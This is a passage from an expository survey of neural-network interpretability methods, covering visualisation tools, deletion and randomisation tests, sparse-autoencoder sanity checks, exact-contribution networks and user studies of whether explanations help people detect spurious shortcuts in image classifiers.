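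Of the tools described here, only ConceptViz lets users change a feature and see how the output changes. A change in the output is good evidence that the feature's direction can influence what the model writes about. But a large strength *s* may create activations that never occur normally, and the test doesn't show how much the model relied on the feature in the unchanged text. In a study with 12 students, one said that users sometimes need several attempts to get a meaningful result. Someone who tries many prompts and strengths may remember only the ones that worked. The students liked the tool, with average ratings between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5.

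The table summarises the differences between the tools:

| Tool | Kind of network | Unit shown | Model-wide view | Per-sample view | What the scores measure | Can the user intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiVis | Classifiers for text, images or numbers | Neuron | Average activations of classes and subsets | One table row per input | Activation | No |
| Summit | Convolutional image classifiers | Channel | Class map and a graph for each class | None | Activation and influence on the next layer | No |
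| ConceptExplainer | Image classifiers | Group of similar image pieces | Concept grid and class comparison | Concept scores for one image | Estimated effect on a class's logit | No |
| ChannelExplorer | Networks with image-like layers | Channel | Class hierarchy and views of each layer | Channel overlay on one image | Activation | Not in the views |
| SAEfarer | Text classifiers | SAE feature | Ranked feature table | One feature's response to a text | Activation and correlation with predictions and errors | Only by changing the text |
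| ConceptViz | Language models | SAE feature | Map of feature descriptions | One feature's response to a text | Activation, and effect when steering | Yes |

### Distances on a map

Most of these tools include a two-dimensional map, where each dot represents an input in ActiVis and ChannelExplorer, a class in Summit, and a feature in ConceptViz. ConceptViz places features with similar written descriptions close together, regardless of what they do in the network. Neighbouring features may therefore have opposite effects on the output, and a feature with a wrong description will appear in the wrong place.

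Even with good data, a flat map has to distort some distances. For example, it can't correctly show four classes that are all equally different from one another, because at most three points on a plane can be equally far apart. If the map arranges the classes in a square, the two diagonal pairs are 41% further apart than the others and look less similar, even though all the pairs are equally different in the network. Activations with hundreds or thousands of dimensions allow much more distortion of this kind.

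In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the map distorted the closeness of two Gemma-2-2B features related to music albums, which were nearest neighbours in the original space. Their tool therefore adds a graph next to the map. It covers the original points with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a node, and connects two nodes if their balls share a point. In the model's middle layers, the map showed two large clusters of features for everyday concepts, while the graph showed several smaller ones.

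ChannelExplorer has a similar safeguard. It finds clusters before flattening the data into a map and draws an outline around each one, so an image can belong to a cluster even if its dot is far from the others. The user can also redraw the map from a different random start, and a pattern that then disappears is suspect. For a particular pair of images, the similarity matrix is more reliable than the map because it shows a value that doesn't depend on the map.

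Huang and colleagues tried a map of dots for ConceptExplainer, but the dots overlapped and were hard to select. The hexagon grid solves this by giving every concept its own tile. But the tiles are evenly spaced, so two adjacent concepts may be almost identical or only loosely related.

### Missing features and thick lines

Tools hide low-ranked features to keep the screen readable. Summit's graph includes only the highest-scoring channels in each layer, and a slider lets the user remove more. The lionfish graph can therefore show no people detectors even if some were active, because none ranked high enough. By default, Yan and colleagues' tool leaves out features whose descriptions don't match the chosen concepts closely enough, so a relevant feature with a poor description doesn't appear.

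The features a tool hides can together make up much of a logit. Suppose one feature contributes 2 to a logit and thirty others contribute 0.2 each. A view that shows only the top feature hides 6 of the logit's 8 points. Showing the hidden features' total contribution would keep users from overestimating the top feature's share. A channel's position in the grid also depends on which classes are selected. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues point out that a channel at the bottom may still be useful for other classes.

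Lines between features are also easy to misread. In Summit, a line's thickness depends on how many images had that connection among the five strongest into the later channel. Suppose connection A narrowly makes the top five on 900 of 1,000 images, while connection B makes it on only 100 but supplies almost all the activation on those. A's line is much thicker, although B matters far more on the images where it appears. The top five are also counted on every image, even when all five are weak.

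The size of a channel's picture in Summit also represents a count of images, not the channel's effect on the class score. A line in Yan and colleagues' graph shows that two groups of features overlap, but not whether one influences the other.

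## How can an explanation be checked against the network?

Researchers can check an explanation by changing the features, the weights or the training data and seeing whether the result matches what the explanation implies. They don't have to ask people whether the explanation looks sensible. For example, if an explanation attributes 3 of the 3.9 points in a "safe" logit to lettering, removing the lettering feature should lower the logit by about 3 points.

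### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test switches features off one after another, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and records the logit at each step. With a good ranking, the logit falls early. An insertion test starts with every feature switched off and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the logit rise early. For image B, the safe with a name stamped across it, the tests give these logits:

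| Test and ranking | Start | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, by contribution | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Deletion, by activation | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Insertion, by contribution | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.86 |
| Insertion, by activation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.08 |

The average, a simple version of the area under the curve, should be low for deletion and high for insertion. Ranking by activation does worse on both because it wastes the first step on the grey background. But the tests only check the order, so an explanation that doubled every contribution would get the same scores.

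Deletion and insertion always agree for a weighted sum like this one, but they may disagree for other models. *CBM-Bench* (2026) applies both tests to concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then classify using only that list. On one dataset, three models did better than the basic design on deletion (about 0.01 against 0.062, where lower is better) but much worse on insertion (about 0.1 against 0.652, where higher is better). Both scores are areas under accuracy curves, so a model that is inaccurate to begin with scores low on both. The tests are therefore safer for comparing rankings on one network than for comparing networks.

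An analyst deletes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature by subtracting its activation times its direction at every token, then running the later layers on what remains. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) checks an SAE's dictionary by comparing the effect of deleting one of its features with the effect of deleting the best match from a second SAE trained with a different random seed. The second SAE may have split the feature, so the paper also tries replacements built from several features.

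### What to put in a deleted feature's place

Switching a feature off usually means setting it to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network's internal parts. The main alternatives are to replace the feature's value with its average or with its value on another input. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), these replacements keep the network closer to its usual activations but remove only the information that varies between inputs.

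Setting a feature to zero can have a very different effect from setting it to its average, just as the choice of baseline can make a large difference to contributions. In the earlier set of 100 safe photographs, the dial's activation is 1 in 90 and 0.2 in the other 10, so its average is 0.92. For a clear photograph, setting the dial to zero lowers the logit by 2, while setting it to its average lowers the logit by only 0.16.

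Any replacement can create combinations of activations that never occur when the network runs normally. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that a network computes all its internal activations from the same input, so they are nearly fixed relative to one another. Changing one while keeping the rest almost certainly produces a combination that no input could produce.

Suppose ears and fur always have equal activations in photographs of dogs, and the "dog" logit is

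*s = 2 × ears − 5 × max(ears − fur, 0)*

With both activations at 1, the logit is 2 and the penalty for ears without fur is zero. Deleting ears lowers the logit by 2. Deleting fur lowers it by 5, because it triggers the penalty. The test would rank fur first because of a part of the network that is never active on real dog photographs.

Tests that delete pixels give the network unfamiliar images, and one remedy is to retrain it on such images. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews this method, called ROAR, and a successor called ROAD, which fills the gaps with plausible content instead of retraining. ROAD's developers found that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class. A retrained network may also rely on different features than the network the analyst wanted to explain.

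Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the replacement matters for pixels. They scored more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the methods' ranking under deletion changed with the replacement. They also proved that the best method depends on the replacement for a plain weighted sum. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods when deleting an input means setting it to zero, but the plain gradient is optimal instead when it means adding uniform noise. This is because zeroing input *x_i* changes the output by *w_i x_i*, while adding noise changes it by *w_i* times the noise, however large *x_i* was.

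Insertion gave more stable rankings, but this is less reassuring because 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. It starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. For deletion, 80% of the score came from fairly normal images. Picard and colleagues found that replacements which removed more information tended to make the images less natural. Their own replacement, an image optimised to produce zero activation in the network's second-to-last layer, improves this trade-off but does not eliminate it.

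A deletion result is more convincing if it holds whether the deleted features are set to zero or to their average values, and if deleting the same number of randomly chosen features has much less effect.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the logits and working down to the first layer. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

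Plain gradients passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, produced almost the same heatmaps with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the contributions no longer matched the originals, which someone looking only at the picture could have missed.

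This test became popular, but later work showed that its results are easy to over-interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that the test favors any change in the explanation, so a method that outputs noise gets an excellent score. A faithful method, however, should keep part of its explanation when only the upper layers are randomized, because the lower layers still determine which features are available. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, whatever their weights are.

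The same applies to learned features. In image A, the clear photograph of a safe, lettering has activation 0, so its contribution is 0 whatever the weights are. Binder and colleagues show that strongly active channels are also likely to keep contributing strongly after the layers above them are randomised. In their comparison, guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test. Yet it and several versions of relevance propagation predicted the effect of covering parts of an image better than gradients and integrated gradients did. Randomisation can therefore identify a method that ignores the weights, but it can't rank the remaining methods.

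### Randomising the dictionary

Researchers now use similar checks for sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained them on language models with random weights. The resulting features received automatic interpretability scores surprisingly close to those of features from a fully trained model, possibly because text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. A feature can then be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned.

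Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. They either froze its encoder or decoder at random starting values and trained the rest, or let the decoder directions move only slightly. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The restricted SAEs also scored 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

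These results discredit the scores more than they discredit SAEs. In the version with movable directions, the directions could also move more than "slightly". They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a direction can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, since the feature and a random starting point are nearly perpendicular in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The SAE may therefore have learned more than the name "frozen" suggests.

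Some scores pass this kind of check, such as Klotz and colleagues' test with edited bird photographs. In their comparison, an existing measure called CKNNA failed because it rated an untrained SAE above the trained ones.

### Planting a known cause

The other tests can't compare an explanation with a correct answer, because nobody knows which features a real network uses. Researchers can create a correct answer by building data in which they know what causes the network's decision. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good heatmap should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so its earlier failure depended partly on the task.

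Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200.

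When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Under these conditions, an SAE might miss a rare shortcut such as a watermark.

Testing a method on data with planted features can show that it fails even when a right answer exists. Success is weaker evidence that the method works on real networks, because the researchers choose the structure of the data. Real features may not be random directions that add up independently, and a network trained on photographs can use combinations that nobody thought to plant.

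### When two features do the same job

Even with perfect replacement values, deleting features one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the output is

*f = max(z₁, z₂)*

and both features have activation 1. Deleting *z₁* leaves the output at 1, and so does deleting *z₂*. Deleting both lowers it to 0. Judged by single deletions, neither feature matters, although together they produce the whole output. Deleting them one after the other gives 1, 1, 0 in either order, and the middle value shows that the remaining feature is enough by itself. With two features, trying both orders covers every combination. With hundreds, a single ranking tests only a few of the possible combinations.

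Redundancy like this could explain why switching off 40 artefact channels in the melanoma detector left it sensitive to a red tint. Shapley values split the credit equally, giving each feature 0.5. That is fair, but *min(z₁, z₂)* gets the same split even though it needs both features.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, replace the single score with sets. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction, whether the other concepts are present or erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction while everything else stays. Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. If the network answers "safe" whenever the output is above 0.5, the sets are:

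| Output | Enough to keep "safe" | Enough to overturn "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| *max(z₁, z₂)* | {z₁} or {z₂} | {z₁, z₂} |
| *min(z₁, z₂)* | {z₁, z₂} | {z₁} or {z₂} |

The sets distinguish the two cases that can't be told apart by their equal credits. Every abductive set also shares at least one concept with every contrastive set. If two such sets shared none, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set intact, so the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. One of the researchers' search algorithms uses this overlap to find both kinds of set together.

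### The cost of finding the sets

With *n* concepts there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and checking even one can take a lot of computation. To confirm that 10 concepts out of 300 are enough, an analyst would have to try every combination of the other 290, which is 2²⁹⁰ runs.

Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which here means that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original answer. The analyst can then erase all 290 other concepts at once. If the prediction stays the same, restoring any of them can't change it, so the check needs only one run of the network's final part.

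The assumption fails when a concept lowers the answer's score. Suppose the network answers "remote control" if the total score is positive, and round buttons contribute 3, a keyboard layout −4 and a small screen 2, for a total of 1. Keeping only the buttons gives 3, so {round buttons} passes the quick check. Restoring the keyboard layout lowers the total to −1 and changes the answer, so the buttons are not enough.

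To see how often this happens, the researchers took the 50 explanations that covered the most images for each behaviour, such as correctly recognising cars, and added up to ten random concepts to each, one at a time. For abductive sets, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the model and behaviour. At the lower end, such a set can hardly be called "enough". Contrastive sets don't depend on the assumption, because if erasing only part of a set already changed the prediction, the search would report that part as a smaller contrastive set instead.

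There are too many candidate sets to check them all, so the searches are limited. One algorithm considers only sets of one or two concepts. Another takes sets found for some images and checks whether they also work for others showing the same behaviour. For cars in a ResNet18 classifier, this produced an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive sets per image with one erasure method. That is too many to read, but in most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer sets accounted for every image. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger ones.

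For some ship photographs, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the network's answer. Other sets looked spurious, such as "coal" for satellite images of annual crops.

The concepts in these experiments are words, not features found inside the network. The researchers translate the network's activations into CLIP's space, erase the directions of the chosen words, and translate the result back. When the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, their own erasure method simply subtracts the part of the activation vector *z* that lies along the word's direction *c*:

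*r = z − (c · z) c*

The translation to CLIP and back can introduce errors even when no word is erased. For VGG19, it reduced the measured strength of "horns" in a group of images from 0.99 to 0.44. A change in the prediction may therefore not be due to the erased word alone. The coverage figures also exclude images whose prediction stayed the same when the whole vocabulary was erased, so they don't apply to decisions that the vocabulary can't explain.

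The definitions don't require words, so an analyst could apply them to channels or SAE features. With thousands of features, the search would be much larger.

### A network whose features add up

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues build a network in which the contributions add up exactly, instead of testing an approximate explanation. The network, FaCT, consists of B-cos layers with a sparse autoencoder between them.

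Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit has no constant and does not set negative results to zero. It scales its weights to length 1, giving *ŵ*, and multiplies the weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input:

*output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B − 1)*

Suppose *B* = 2 and the input is (3, 4). If a unit's weights are (0.6, 0.8), they point in the same direction as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. If the weights are (1, 0), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. Training therefore favours weights that line up with the patterns they detect.

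For any one input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the unit acts like a weighted sum with weights *ŵ* × |cos|^(*B* − 1). A stack of such layers also reduces to a single weighted sum for that input, but the weights change with the input.

The sparse autoencoder sits inside the forward pass, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction. It has no constants either, and for a given input its encoder only multiplies each weighted sum by 0 or 1. The whole network is therefore a weighted sum for each image, which gives two exact equations:

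*logit of class c = Σ_k contribution of feature k to c*

*activation of feature k = Σ_i contribution of pixel value i to k*

The first equation gives the per-sample explanation, and the second gives a heatmap for each feature. The explanation needs no separate term for reconstruction error, because whatever the autoencoder loses never reaches the classifier. The same calculation works between layers. In an example of a school bus, an early feature for yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit, and an early feature for curves contributes 2.9% of a later "wheel" feature.

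FaCT's autoencoders slightly reduce accuracy. Compared with the same B-cos networks without them, FaCT lost less than 3 points on ImageNet, for both convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Classifying 50,000 images with one of the convolutional networks took 108 to 112 seconds instead of 104.

### Does an exact sum pass the deletion test?

A contribution in FaCT is an exact share of the logit, but removing the feature would not necessarily lower the logit by that amount. In the earlier example, the unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4) has an output of 5, which divides into contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Removing the first input leaves (0, 4), with a weighted sum of 3.2 and a cosine of 0.8, so the output is 2.56. The output falls by 2.44 rather than 1.8 because the cosine also falls.

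FaCT therefore still needs a deletion test. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes and deleted features in order of contribution. The logit and accuracy fell faster than when the same features were ranked by saliency, which uses gradients, or by Sobol indices, which estimate importance by switching many random combinations of features on and off. The advantage was largest in earlier layers.

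The comparison puts Sobol indices at a slight disadvantage. CRAFT uses a few features per class and computes the indices with 32 sampling designs. FaCT has up to 16,384 features, so it used only four designs to keep the computation feasible, and even that took more than 32,000 runs per image.

In the earlier layers, deleting just a few features made the accuracy collapse. These features were active on every image, probably because the autoencoder uses them to represent the average activation. The researchers take the collapse as evidence that the contributions are faithful. It does support the ranking, but a feature active on every image can't explain why the network classified a particular one as a school bus, and removing it leaves activations unlike those of any photograph. The more persuasive evidence comes from repeating the test without deleting these features. The sudden collapse disappeared,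 and the exact contributions still gave the best ranking.

### A basketball game misread as volleyball

One FaCT network classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball. Heatmaps for the two logits don't show clearly why. The contributions show that features for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs supported both answers. Among the strongest features, one supported only "volleyball" and another supported only "basketball".

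Because the classes share a dictionary, the analyst can see that the same jersey feature supports both. The class-specific method CRAFT, applied to the same photograph, produced a "floor" feature for each sport with no indication that the two were related.

The shared features explain why the two sports had close scores, but not necessarily why volleyball scored higher. As with the husky and the shih-tzu, that depends on the difference between the features' contributions to the two classes. The researchers report each contribution as a percentage of the positive total for its class, so subtracting the percentages doesn't give this difference. For example, 20% of 10 points is more than 25% of 6. Comparing the raw contributions would show which features put volleyball ahead, and deleting the volleyball feature would show whether the answer changes to basketball.

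### Exact for which network?

FaCT can't explain an ordinary ResNet50 that is already in use, because its sums are exact for a different network, one with different layers and an autoencoder in the middle. Even if the two networks are similarly accurate, one might recognise safes by their dials and the other by watermarks. This objection no longer applies if the developer deploys FaCT itself, because then the explained network is also the one that makes the decisions.

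An exact sum can also consist of features that nobody understands. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge this, and participants in their user study gave some of their features low ratings for interpretability. If a feature supplies exactly 2 points of a logit but responds to no recognisable pattern, the analyst knows how much it mattered but little else about it. The researchers leave open whether a model without such features could be as accurate.

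The explanation also depends on the choice of dictionary. When the researchers trained autoencoders on the same layer with different numbers of active features, the dictionaries had stability scores of 0.76 and 0.70 in the two layers they checked, where 1 would mean identical. Each dictionary produces a slightly different network with its own exact sums, so the same answer can be attributed to different features.

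## Do these explanations help people judge a model?

An explanation can match the network's computation and still be of no use to the person reading it. To find out, researchers show people explanations and give them a task. The tasks vary a lot, as these examples for the photograph of a stamped safe illustrate:

| Task | Example question |
|---|---|
| Naming | What do this feature's reference images have in common? |
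| Matching | Which of these new images shows the same feature? |
| Predicting | Would the network still answer "safe" without the stamp? |
| Detecting reliance | Did the stamp affect the answer? |

Someone can name and match the lettering feature perfectly without knowing whether it adds 3 points to the logit or none. Someone else may see from a heatmap that the stamp mattered without being able to say what the network detected there. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at another. The newest studies of feature-level explanations mostly test naming and matching, so they provide little evidence of whether people can judge the model.

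### Did the black border matter?

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people can detect reliance on a spurious feature. They trained two versions of VGG-16 on photographs. For one, they added a black border 9 pixels wide only to images from 30 classes, so the border helped predict the class. For the other, they added the border to every image, so it didn't help.

They then put the border on new photographs and selected cases where they knew the right answer. Cropping out the border lowered the first network's logit by at least 20% (31.2% on average) and changed the second network's by less than 2%.

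The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and didn't need any background in AI. The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five kinds of explanation. Four groups saw a single heatmap for the whole decision, made with one of these methods:

- integrated gradients
- relevance propagation
- SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, here for regions of the image
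- Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activation maps, weighted by their gradients

The fifth group saw the four most relevant channels according to concept relevance propagation. Each channel came with a heatmap, masked reference images and a suggested text label.

Each person judged 14 explanations, seven from each network, and answered whether the border had affected the prediction. With feature-level explanations, people answered correctly in 89.1% of cases where the border had an effect and 72.6% of cases where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, so its users did little better than guessing when the border had no effect. With integrated gradients, they were 53.7% and 49.7%, both close to chance.

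Participants also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations on ten-point scales, which the researchers converted to percentages:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Relevance propagation | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

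The feature-level group was significantly more accurate than every other group. The researchers say they chose 25 people per group so that these differences would be significant. If they chose that number after seeing results, the tests overstate the significance, but a 17-point lead over Grad-CAM is unlikely to be only luck.

### What the border study leaves open

The feature-level group saw reference images and text labels as well as an extra set of heatmaps. An automatic system wrote the labels, and the researchers refined them where they thought it necessary. A label that mentioned a border or frame would almost give the answer away. No group saw the feature heatmaps without the labels, or the labels alone, so the study supports the combination but doesn't show which part helped.

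False alarms are also a bigger problem than one would expect from the accuracy figure. Half of the cases in the study involved reliance on the border, but in a real audit most suspicions may be unfounded. If only 100 of 1,000 decisions depended on a border, then at the rates above, users of the feature-level explanations would correctly flag 89 of them, but also about 247 of the other 900. Nearly three quarters of their alarms would be false. The explanations could still help users choose which cases to test, for example by cropping the image.

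Some of these false alarms may come from the explanations rather than their readers. The researchers noticed that the heatmaps sometimes marked the border as very important even for the network that didn't depend on it.

The most important limitation is that the participants knew what to look for, because the question named the border. They only had to check whether the explanation showed it affecting the decision. An auditor who suspects nothing would first have to notice the border, then wonder whether it matters. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this prior knowledge may have affected the results, and they leave unexplored faults to later work.

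### Confident and wrong

People who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, although their accuracy was close to chance. The feature-level group was almost as confident, and the 0.9-point difference is well within the margin of error, so confidence couldn't be used to tell the best explanations from the worst. People who saw Grad-CAM were the least confident but the second most accurate.

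People rated the finely detailed heatmaps from relevance propagation and integrated gradients as the clearest, and gave the lowest clarity ratings to the two kinds of explanation that led to the most correct answers. The researchers suggest that the feature-level explanations may have overwhelmed some participants with information. A company that chose the explanation method its users found clearest might well choose one that doesn't help them.

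Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a larger study of heatmaps, *See What I Mean?* They showed each of 455 people 16 images with heatmaps and asked whether the network's prediction for each image was correct. People were right 51.4% of the time, but their average confidence was 73%. Changing the colours of the heatmaps did not significantly affect accuracy. About 58% of the participants described their experience with explainable AI as intermediate or advanced.

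This study didn't include feature-level explanations, and its task differs from detecting which features a network relies on. A network can use sensible features and still be wrong, so even a perfect explanation might not show whether the answer is correct. Labarta and colleagues mention the task's design as a possible reason for the low accuracy.

### Features that people find interpretable

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate features of FaCT, their network with exact contributions. The volunteers saw the ten images that activated each feature most, and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent the feature seemed. The study covered 100 features from an early layer and 100 from a late one, plus 60 ordinary channels for comparison.

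The researchers prepared two versions of every FaCT feature, one with heatmaps on the ten images and one without. They divided the resulting 460 questions among ten groups so that nobody saw both versions of a feature. With 38 participants in total, each version received only about four ratings.

Participants found the FaCT features far more interpretable than the channels. Heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer features by about half a point on average. They helped most with simple patterns, such as upward-facing curves, whose rating rose by 2.5 points. This is plausible, since a small curve is hard to pick out in ten whole photographs that have little else in common.

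However, the chart of this effect includes only features that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and this selection can create an apparent improvement. Suppose people would give a feature 3 on average, with or without heatmaps. If the four who saw no heatmaps happened to average 2.5, the chart would include the feature. The other group would probably average close to 3, which would look like a gain of half a point. Comparing all 200 features would avoid this problem.

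The ratings agreed with the researchers' automatic measure of consistency, the C²-score. For late-layer features, all 38 participants' rankings correlated positively with it, 20 of them above 0.7. But the ratings don't show whether participants identified a feature correctly, because someone who mistook a licence-plate detector for a car detector could still give it a 5.

### Matching a feature to an image

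Matching tasks have a right answer. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to evaluate a method that starts from words. A language model lists visual attributes of a class, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill, and a segmentation system finds them in photographs. The method then computes a direction for each attribute in the network's activations.

The 58 participants saw photographs with one concept highlighted and looked for the best match among five concepts from the same class. They each judged 15 examples, taken from ConEx and two older methods, ACE and MCD. They also said which concepts they recognised and described those in a word or two. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were, on a scale where 1 means identical:

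| Method | Correct matches | Concepts recognised | Similarity for the same concept | Similarity between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

ConEx did best on every measure. People said they recognised more concepts from MCD than from ACE, both older methods, but they matched far fewer of MCD's correctly. The difference in recognition wasn't statistically significant. One possible reason for the poor matching is that MCD's concepts were too alike, since people described different ones in similar words. If three of the five candidates are dogs' faces, someone can recognise a dog's face and still choose the wrong candidate.

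The accuracy figures are hard to compare with guessing because participants could choose up to three candidates or none. One random choice would be right 20% of the time, while three would include the right answer 60% of the time. The chance level also depends on how the researchers scored multiple answers.

ConEx's concepts begin as words for visible parts of an object, so it isn't surprising that people can recognise and describe them. This also gives ConEx an advantage that has little to do with the network. The study shows that people understand the concepts, but it doesn't show that they understand the decision any better.

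### When a sensible explanation is the wrong one

Elisha and colleagues also asked participants to rate the sets of concepts for ten ImageNet classes, with no competing method for comparison. On a ten-point scale, the sets averaged 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they matched the class.

A high correspondence score is a good sign only if the network relies on the concepts in the explanation. If a network recognises tench by the fingers holding the fish, an accurate explanation has to include fingers. Participants would probably score it lower than an inaccurate explanation that listed scales and fins.

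The user study of local-global sparse autoencoders has the same problem. The 32 volunteers in Benou and Riklin Raviv's naming survey also judged the links between image features and patch features. For each link, they saw three photographs with heatmaps and said whether the highlighted region was a valid part of a named object, such as a burrito.

Participants accepted more of the links from the learned bridge than of those based on how often features occur together, and the bridge's scores varied less. However, the survey covered only ten image features for each method, and the researchers drew each set separately, so some of the difference may come from which features they drew.

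Participants were told to answer "No" if the heatmap highlighted irrelevant background or an unrelated object. A link from "tench" to fingers would therefore count as a mistake, even if the model had learned that association. This is a reasonable test of whether the method finds parts of objects, but someone looking for shortcuts needs to see the links it penalises.

### Predicting a unit's response

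Before sparse autoencoders became common, an important question was whether people could predict a unit's response from pictures of what activates it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this by showing people such pictures for one channel and asking which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic feature visualisations and 92% with real photographs, which the study had included only as a simple baseline.

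Later work makes this result look less reassuring. The task compared photographs with very different activations, but Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's top images are a poor guide to its weaker activations. A person could therefore score 92% and still misunderstand much of what the unit contributes. However, Colin and colleagues compared dictionary features with neurons and showed that the choice of unit can make the task easier.

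### Predicting the network's answer

People can predict a unit's response without knowing how the network uses it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people predict the answers of a whole classifier. Participants studied examples of its answers with heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new images. The three scenarios used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and difficult cases from ImageNet. Across 1,150 participants, the usefulness of heatmaps varied widely between scenarios.

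Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) used the same test for *CRAFT*, their factorisation method, and came close to comparing the model-wide and per-sample views directly. Some participants saw only the concepts for each class, while others also saw where those concepts appeared in individual images. Both groups could be compared with the earlier heatmap groups, who saw explanations of single samples.

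In the husky and leaf scenarios, CRAFT's full explanations helped people more than any heatmap did, and showing only the concepts was also among the best methods. In the ImageNet scenario, no method did better than giving people no explanation. The model-wide view may therefore be enough to reveal a simple rule that a classifier applies to many images. It would be less likely to help with unusual mistakes, which may each have a different cause.

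The comparison is still incomplete, because the heatmap groups saw which pixels mattered but not which features did. A lower score in those groups could mean that explanations of single samples are less useful, or that pixels are less informative than features. The border study doesn't resolve this ambiguity either, because its feature-level group saw both a catalogue of features and explanations of individual decisions, and no group saw the catalogue alone.

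### Faults that nobody has pointed out

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder problem of unknown shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in training data and evaluated heatmaps, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training images. These methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which shortcut to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also make a model appear to rely on a shortcut when it didn't, as they sometimes did in the border study.

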